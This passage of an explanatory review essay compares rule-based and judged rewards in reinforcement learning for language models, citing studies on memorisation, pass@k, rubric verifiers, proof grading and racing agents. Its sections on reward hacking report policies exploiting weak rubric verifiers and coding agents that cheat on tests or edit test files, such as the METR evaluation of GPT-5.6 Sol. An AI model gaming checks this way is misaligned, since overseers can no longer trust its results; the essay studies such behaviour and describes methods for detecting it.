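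Others suspect that the test questions were in the Qwen models' earlier training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how training on spurious rewards switches a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. By contrast, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens.

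The AIME results of Shao and colleagues are partly consistent with memorisation. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 exam. On the 2025 exam, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards that didn't use the correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better. But the exams may differ in difficulty, and memorisation doesn't explain why asking for Python helped so much.

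These findings make the maths results of Yin and colleagues harder to interpret, because their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, belongs to the same family. They didn't train it on random rewards, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 71.6% to about 79% depended on the reward containing any information.

### Solving new problems or solving old ones more often

The usual test score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, called pass@1. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt at a problem has the same probability p of success,

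pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves each of them in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average scores would be:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 32 | 97% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve one of the problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with RLVR on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters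 scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training, and its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 steadily fell. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve almost every problem that a trained model could. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the score at every number of attempts. They conclude that current RLVR makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

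One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its advantage over the original, most clearly on AIME 2025.

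Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck. They also checked solutions to some of the hardest maths problems by hand, and found that for most of them the original model had reached at least one right answer by correct reasoning. Their sample was small, but the reply relied on another language model to check the reasoning, and that model may have made mistakes. At most, the evidence from both sides shows that RLVR makes correct solutions more frequent, and that whether it adds new ones depends on how we count them.

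The result may also depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can enable a model to do things its original version could not.

Pass@k also offers a rough way to compare how much variety each kind of reward leaves in a model's answers, because repeated attempts help only if they differ. Yin and colleagues measured it on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

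| Prompts and reward | One attempt | 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 7.7% | 33.3% |
| Maths, program | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Maths, reward model | 12.5% | 38.9% |
| Web questions, model verifier | 12.1% | 42.2% |
| Web questions, reward model | 11.4% | 35.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 11.7% | 36.7% |

On maths prompts, the two rewards gave the same result at 32 attempts. On web questions, the verifier led by 6.6 points, or six problems, which is too few to show that reward models reduce variety. All the trained models still beat the original at 32 attempts, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments the original often took the lead only after more attempts than that. On the 2026 exam alone, the original had already overtaken both the maths model trained with the program and the chat model by 32 attempts. Pass@k also doesn't measure variety in stories or essays, where readers may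 care about it more.

### Training a model to think before it chats

Qwen3-4B-Base had to learn to behave like an assistant at the same time as it learned from the reward. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, began with a model that had already learned the basics. They gave Llama-3.1-8B about 6,000 example answers, each with a written plan before the reply, and then trained it with GRPO on chat, maths or both. A reward model scored the chat replies, and the maths reward depended on getting the right answer. WildBench, another chat test, runs from −100 to 100:

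| Training after the examples | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 29.7% | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4% | 52.3% | 38.1 |
| Maths only | 24.7% | 28.5% | −1.8 |
| Half chat, half maths | 24.0% | 39.0% | 33.2 |

With the written plans, maths training did not improve conversation, and chat training raised maths scores by less than a point. Without the plans, chat training raised the MATH500 score from 13.0% to 18.8%, while maths training raised it to 21.5%. Maths training still did little to improve conversation.

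The starting model probably explains the difference from the Qwen3 results. Maths training can make an untrained model better at conversation by teaching it to give a complete answer and stop, but a model that already does this has less to gain. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, on maths with the program. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1. The kind of task and reward therefore seems to matter more once a model has learned the basics.

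Thinking first also helped with chat. In matched runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that wrote a plan before each reply scored 52.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 46.7% for one that replied directly. People preferred its replies 62% of the time in a small blind test, but with only 50 prompts the difference could be due to chance. After training, the best model's plans more often began by listing the requirements and more often returned to earlier points to revise them. Bhaskar and colleagues can't tell whether training taught these habits or strengthened ones the model already had, so the dispute over RLVR applies to judged rewards too.

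The choice of judge made a large difference. The planning model scored 40.9 on WildBench with a newer Skywork reward model, but only −5.9 with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model. This gap is a reason for caution about the results of Yin and colleagues, who used only Skywork models. It also supports the view that the reliability of the check matters more than whether a program or a model performs it.

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their model with a similar Qwen model that another team had trained on checklists. Their model averaged 48.3 on four chat and writing tests, while the checklist model averaged 32.1. This suggests that judgement doesn't have to be divided into criteria to be useful for training, but the two teams used different training methods as well as different rewards. Rubrics can also improve performance on tasks with an answer key, as Gunjal and colleagues found with multiple-choice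 science questions.

Chat training lowered the planning model's score from 56.0% to 36.4% on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions such as "do not use commas". Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether an answer follows such instructions. A program can check for commas perfectly, so this result supports adding separate checks for requirements that an overall score misses, as Liao and colleagues did for creative writing.

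## Whether judged rewards fail sooner than rule-based ones

Every reward leaves something out, whether it comes from a program or a judge. The two kinds should therefore be compared by how long a policy can train before its quality stops rising with its score. Karpathy and the DeepSeek researchers expected this to happen sooner with judged rewards, but Gao and colleagues measured the overoptimisation curve only for neural reward models.

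A reward can fail because the verifier makes mistakes, such as accepting a wrong answer, and a better verifier helps with this. Even when the verifier makes no mistakes, a reward can fail because the criteria leave out something important, which a better verifier can't correct.

### A judge that gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both problems at Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues had developed their rubric rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. The reward was the same weighted average Gunjal and colleagues used, with a language model as the training verifier.

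In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The runs otherwise had the same settings. GPT-4o mini also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. Mahmoud and colleagues used its verdicts to calculate an exploitation rate every 25 training steps:

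exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier accepts it now but did not accept it 25 steps earlier. Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria for an answer about chest pain:

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel judges who reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
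| Says to call an ambulance and explains why | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Advises against driving to hospital | 2 | 0 of 3 |

Only the first criterion counts as an incorrect credit, so the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The study calculated the rate over 300 test prompts in each subject:

| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeserved credits before training, medicine (share of all verdicts) | 10.3% | 4.8% |
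| Undeserved credits before training, science (share of all verdicts) | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, about two thirds of the newly credited weight in medicine went to criteria that the whole panel rejected. This share, the exploitation rate, can rise because undeserved credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. Real improvements did run out in this case. The panel's average score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, still above its starting value, while the weak verifier's score kept rising until around the end.

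HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). With the strong verifier, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Larger policies didn't solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

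They also used language models to describe 53,447 incorrect credits and sort them by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, as when it said to call an ambulance but didn't explain why. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left incomplete. In the other 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a related but different idea. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that contain an "and" into separate items might help, since in a third of all cases the answer missed one half of such a criterion.

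The panel can be wrong too. In a separate test against medical experts' pass-or-fail labels, the three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal importance. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. Since the strong verifier agreed with experts about as well as the panel models did, some of the 15–21% of credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved. Each training run took place only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

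### Deciding when to stop

Grading every criterion with three expensive models is impractical for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric:

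self-internalisation gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy would write much the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so engineers could use it to decide when to stop training. The training verifier's score did not show when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

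The experiment also showed that training had taught the policy little of the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model scored about 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without the rubric in its instructions.

### A rubric that leaves things out

A strong verifier can still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues used 500 prompts to compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong verifier. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

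The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers covered more but contained more mistakes, and their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training.

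Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding inclusion far more than they penalised errors. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

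This could happen even with a simple rubric. Suppose it has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require a particular fact, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and no errors scores 5/10. A long answer with seven of the facts and one false statement scores 7/10. Three more false statements would not lower its score, because it has already failed the only criterion that covers them.

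The evidence for this explanation is correlational. When the policy's answers met more inclusion criteria, they also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with the number of criteria met, which suggests that answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Nobody trained a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether it would avoid the problem.

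The instructions to the judges may also have exaggerated the decline. They required judges to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubric had encouraged. No doctors or patients compared the answers, so people might value the extra detail more than the judges did.

The verifier's quality mattered here too. By one judge's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one.

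These results also call for caution about HealthBench scores. The policy's score rose from about 21% to 31%, but in 57% of the HealthBench comparisons with a clear result, most judges working without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. Ratings fell less on HealthBench than on the study's own prompts, with overall quality down 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's better balance, with 22.5% of its weight on avoidance. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and these judges didn't use them, so the rubrics' balance can't explain the smaller drop. A simpler explanation is that answers lengthened less on HealthBench prompts, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

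### A boat that circled instead of racing

Rules can leave out what matters as easily as rubrics can. In a well-known example, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

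The game counted the points correctly, so a more accurate verifier would have changed nothing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps towards a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward adds reward for progress and subtracts the same amount when the agent loses that progress. Without discounting, a boat that returns to its starting point would then receive no net reward for the trip.

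OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Anyone watching could have seen that it wasn't racing, even if they hadn't thought to forbid circling in advance, so a judged reward could have corrected the rule that failed.

### Two kinds of verifier on the same maths problems

CoastRunners and medical rubrics are too different to show which kind of reward fails sooner. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison because it uses both programs and models to verify answers to the same maths problems.

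More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. But on average, the programs accepted only 86% of the right answers, and only 78% on one difficult dataset. For example, they could reject "180 minutes" when the answer key had "3 hours". They also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models.

Huang and colleagues then had a small language model recheck the answers that a program had rejected. At this stage, the small model's judgement improved the reward. Qwen2.5-7B reached a best average score of 57.3 on six maths benchmarks when trained with both the program and the small model, compared with 55.0 when trained with the program alone.

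Next, they trained the small model to be a better verifier. Among the answers that the program had rejected, 73% of the model's acceptances were now correct, up from 68%, and it accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%. However, the policy learned to write answers with patterns that the improved verifier wrongly accepted, which the researchers detected by comparing the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts. The policy's best score was 55.6, slightly above the result with the program alone but below the 57.3 it had reached with the less accurate verifier.

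This is the most direct evidence that judged rewards fail sooner. The programs' mistakes mostly withheld credit from right answers, which slows learning but gives a policy little to exploit. The model's mistakes gave credit to wrong answers, and training made those answers more common. In further tests, meaningless text easily fooled model verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, but those that gave only a verdict were more robust. A training run with one of these verdict-only verifiers showed no reward hacking.

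### Weak tests and small models

Programs that test code have more room for error than programs that match answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites Rajan's audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

The paper tests what such mistakes do to training by comparing two groups of models trained with GRPO on the same 250 short Python exercises. The reward for one group depended on the original tests, about three per exercise, and the reward for the other depended on about 105 extra tests per exercise. The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each reward.

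With the original tests, about 15% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests. This share stayed about the same from the start of training through step 400. On exercises that the models had not practised, the two groups finished only 0.2 percentage points apart. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones. Two other small models gave similar results. Runs of 800 steps with these models also showed no growth in the share, although the test could have missed a modest increase for one of them.

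By contrast, the exploitation rate rose throughout training when GPT-4o mini was the verifier. The policies and tasks were also different, so these results do not establish that weak tests are safer than weak judges. The coding models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that on long coding tasks the "verification gap" grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the code. It also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a verifier that consistently accepted certain wrong answers could make training collapse.

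### Capable models that game programmed tests

Besides making mistakes that the tests miss, more capable models can cheat. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave AI coding agents programming problems in an environment where cheating on the tests was easy. They observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both of these and Google's Gemini CLI. To detect cheating, they used extra hidden tests, checks for edited test files, and a language model that judged the agents' work. The judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

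Cheating can make it impossible to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. The test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

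METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
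| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the highest figure is far beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

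These results show that capable models can find and use weaknesses in programmed tests. The models had already been trained, so the results don't show that training on rule-based rewards taught them to cheat. If engineers used the same tests as a training reward and counted attempts to cheat as successes, training would make cheating more common.

### Finding faults in rules and judges

Rules and judges have different weaknesses, and researchers use different methods to find and fix them:

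| | Programmed tests and scores | Model judges with rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common mistakes | Reject right answers in an unusual form, or accept faulty code | Accept partial, implied or loosely related content |
| Common omissions | Cases that no test covers, or goals that the score ignores | Padding, irrelevance and false statements |
| Ways to detect failure | Hidden tests, planted loopholes, or a judge that reads the work | Stronger judges, or comparisons without the rubric |
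| Ways to repair it | Add tests, close loopholes or change the score | Use a better judge, rewrite criteria or add penalties |

A program's faults are easier to search for in advance because it normally gives the same verdict on the same input. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers before training by fuzzing, which means trying many unusual inputs to find software defects. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) repairs programmed verifiers and then tests them with stronger agents that played no part in the repairs, since a stronger agent may easily spot a loophole that a weaker one misses.

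Researchers can also detect some cheating with certainty. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes planting a known loophole in a task so that a program can record whenever a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this to 89 realistic coding tasks. ImpossibleBench gives a model written instructions that contradict the programmed tests, so a model that passes must have ignored the instructions. These methods measure how willing a model is to cheat, but a planted loophole doesn't reveal whether the task has others that nobody has noticed.

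Nobody can plant every possible weakness in a medical rubric or run a hidden test to determine whether the whole answer is good. Mahmoud and colleagues could detect omissions only by asking other judges for an overall opinion. They suggest repairs such as changing the balance of weights, adding criteria for specific errors, and updating rubrics during training, but they didn't test any of these.

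### Using a program for part of the judgement

Engineers can also reduce a judge's mistakes by giving some of its work to a program. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed at Huawei for questions about images. Suppose a question asks which year on a chart had the highest sales and how the reader can tell. A language model finds the year in the answer, and a program compares it with the reference answer. A language model judges the explanation, because a correct explanation can be worded in many ways.

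The model that extracts the year from the answer never receives the reference, so it can't copy the right year from the reference when the answer doesn't contain it. Neither extraction nor judging uses the image, because the model could work out the correct answer from it and give credit for something the policy never wrote. The system also uses gating, so an answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward.

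To test the verifier, Yu and colleagues created 1,000 faulty answers and measured how often it gave undeserved credit:

| Type of faulty answer | With program checks | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis but no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the verifier | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The program checks helped with every type, and accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed (95.0% with them, 95.3% without). But answers written to fool the verifier still received undeserved credit 18% of the time. For these answers, the error rate was higher on criteria with a program check (21.4%) than on criteria left to the judge (13.7%). The program compares values exactly, but a model still has to extract them correctly. The two groups of criteria also test different things, so the difference in error rates doesn't mean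 that the judge was the better verifier.

Yu and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets, using either their system or ordinary RLVR. Across 15 benchmarks, the models trained with their system averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for RLVR. The original model averaged 73.5. They chose the best checkpoint from each run using these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of both methods.

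On many benchmarks, RLVR improved early and then levelled off or declined, while the combined reward kept its gains for longer. This is evidence that adding judgement does not always make a reward fail sooner. Yu and colleagues attribute RLVR's decline to overfitting, not to the policy gaming the program. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so the extra criteria may have given the policy more to learn from.

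Checking part of a rubric with a program doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks. Yu and colleagues used rubrics that frontier models wrote before training, and they acknowledge that these may leave out details of the image or steps in the reasoning. Their rubrics also stay fixed during training, whereas Motwani and colleagues added criteria during training.

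## Where the distinction between rule and judgement breaks down

Huawei's system for questions about images uses a program for part of each assessment and a model for another part. Other rewards mix rules and judgement less visibly. A test suite can contain its author's opinions, and a fixed formula can still produce a changing training signal.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests are the standard rule-based reward for code, but people decide what the tests check. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, uses tests from the developers who fixed each problem. OpenAI warns that such tests can be too strict, because the developers wrote them to check one particular fix rather than every valid solution. Tests can also be too lenient, because a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, care about more than whether the code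 works.

METR has measured this gap twice. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without substantial further work:

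| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the core function, the submissions that passed had much the same problems as those that failed, although four submissions are too few to establish this. The researchers roughly estimated, without asking the maintainers, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

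A larger study by METR (2026) did use maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they weren't told which submissions came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. Even then, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI submissions that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. Some rejected submissions were merely untidy, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

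The comparison put the models at one disadvantage, because they had a single attempt, whereas a human developer could normally respond to reviewers. So METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and later models may do better.

The maintainers' verdicts were also an imperfect standard. They rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted, whereas a test suite normally gives the same code the same result. Much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

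In software, the distinction between rule and judgement breaks down because the rule depends on an earlier judgement about what to test. Engineers also can't tell which kind of reward they need from the number of criteria alone. A program can check both function and formatting without a judge, but a person or a model would still have to decide whether the code is easy to read.

### Sportsmanship as a formula

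Racing has an obvious rule-based reward: finishing ahead of the other cars. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony AI trained a program, Gran Turismo Sophy, to compete with the best players of a PlayStation racing game. The program also had to drive fairly. Human stewards use their judgement to decide which collisions deserve a penalty, because the sport's rules are ambiguous and the context matters. The game reported when two cars touched, but not who was to blame.

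The researchers built the reward as a weighted sum and tuned the weights by hand. It included rewards for progress and passing, and penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and losing grip. The passing reward turned negative when an opponent regained ground, so the car could not profit from repeatedly dropping back and overtaking, as the boat in CoastRunners had profited from circling. Three further penalties stood in for sportsmanship:

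| Penalty | When it applied | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any collision | The car touched another car, whoever was at fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end collision | The car hit one in front | Grew with the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision (fastest track only) | The car hit another from behind or the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without being hit from behind | Fixed |

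None of these penalties measures sportsmanship directly. The researchers had tried to write rules that assigned blame more accurately, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting policies much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the car could benefit from collisions that the rules excused. Penalising every collision worked better, even though it sometimes punished the car for other drivers' mistakes. On the fastest track, however, raising that penalty made the car drive too cautiously, so the researchers added the penalty for unsporting collisions.

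People also exercised judgement after training. The researchers saved policies at regular intervals and narrowed them down by lap times and collision counts. A committee then studied rankings, charts and videos to choose the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved. Test drivers raced against the final candidates, and their opinions influenced the choice. The committee weighed speed against sportsmanship by judgement, although training had used only a formula. No algorithm trained on the committee's decisions, so the policies had little opportunity to exploit the committee's mistakes.

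Four leading human players beat four copies of Sophy by 86 points to 70 in July 2021. The researchers then used a larger network, a better mix of opponents and slightly different rewards, and Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. In the final race, the stewards gave Sophy two penalties for excessive contact and the human team one, so the reward formula came close to the stewards' standard but did not match it.

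Each training run used a programmed reward, but people's judgement of the results shaped the reward for later runs. The reward was therefore fixed within each run but changed over the course of the project.

### Checking a proof

In mathematics, very similar work can be checked by a rule or by judgement. A program can match a numerical answer against a key, but a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and many problems require a proof instead of a number. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, but someone must still check that the formal version of the problem matches the original. If the proof is in ordinary language, a person or a model has to grade it.

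Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek trained a model to do this grading. They collected 17,503 contest problems that required proofs, had a language model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one received 0. The grader had to list a proof's faults and then give a score. If it used the required format, a program calculated

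grader's reward = 1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|

If a mathematician scored a proof at 0 and the grader gave it 0.5, for example, the grader earned 0.5.

This formula checks the score but not the reasons for it. A grader could correctly give a bad proof 0, cite an error that wasn't there, and still receive the full reward. The researchers therefore had mathematicians assess the grader's written criticisms, and used these assessments to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the cited faults exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

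The average rating of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier gave these ratings and also supplied part of the reward, so the grader may partly have learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

Next, the researchers trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Its reward was

0.76 × grader's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × quality of self-criticism

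again provided that the format was correct. If the quality of the self-criticism is 1, the formula gives these rewards:

| Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof therefore earns more by admitting this than by claiming success.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the researchers retrained the grader on new proofs. To label these proofs, the researchers had the grader assess each one several times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds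 of training, this process completely replaced human labelling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation, since the model started with 64 attempts at each problem and graded each attempt 64 times. Mathematicians checked the final proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grading. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six Olympiad problems. The two systems differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but DeepSeek's system solved as many problems with proofs in ordinary language.

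Grading a proof requires judgement, but unlike most judgement it has one main criterion, whether the proof is valid, and competent mathematicians normally agree on the answer. In these respects it is closer to matching an answer than to grading an essay. The reward also comes from both a rule and judgement. A program trained the grader by comparing its scores with human judgements, and the grader's judgements then trained the proof writer.

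### Praise that fades

The mathematicians scored each proof without regard to how well the model usually did, but people who train an animal or a robot may take its usual performance into account. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a scale from −50 to +50, with scolding and a mild electric shock at the negative end and praise and treats at the positive.

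The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a dog that walked across the green squares, others saw one that took a safe but slow detour, and the rest saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers gave this feedback on its first step:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
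| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

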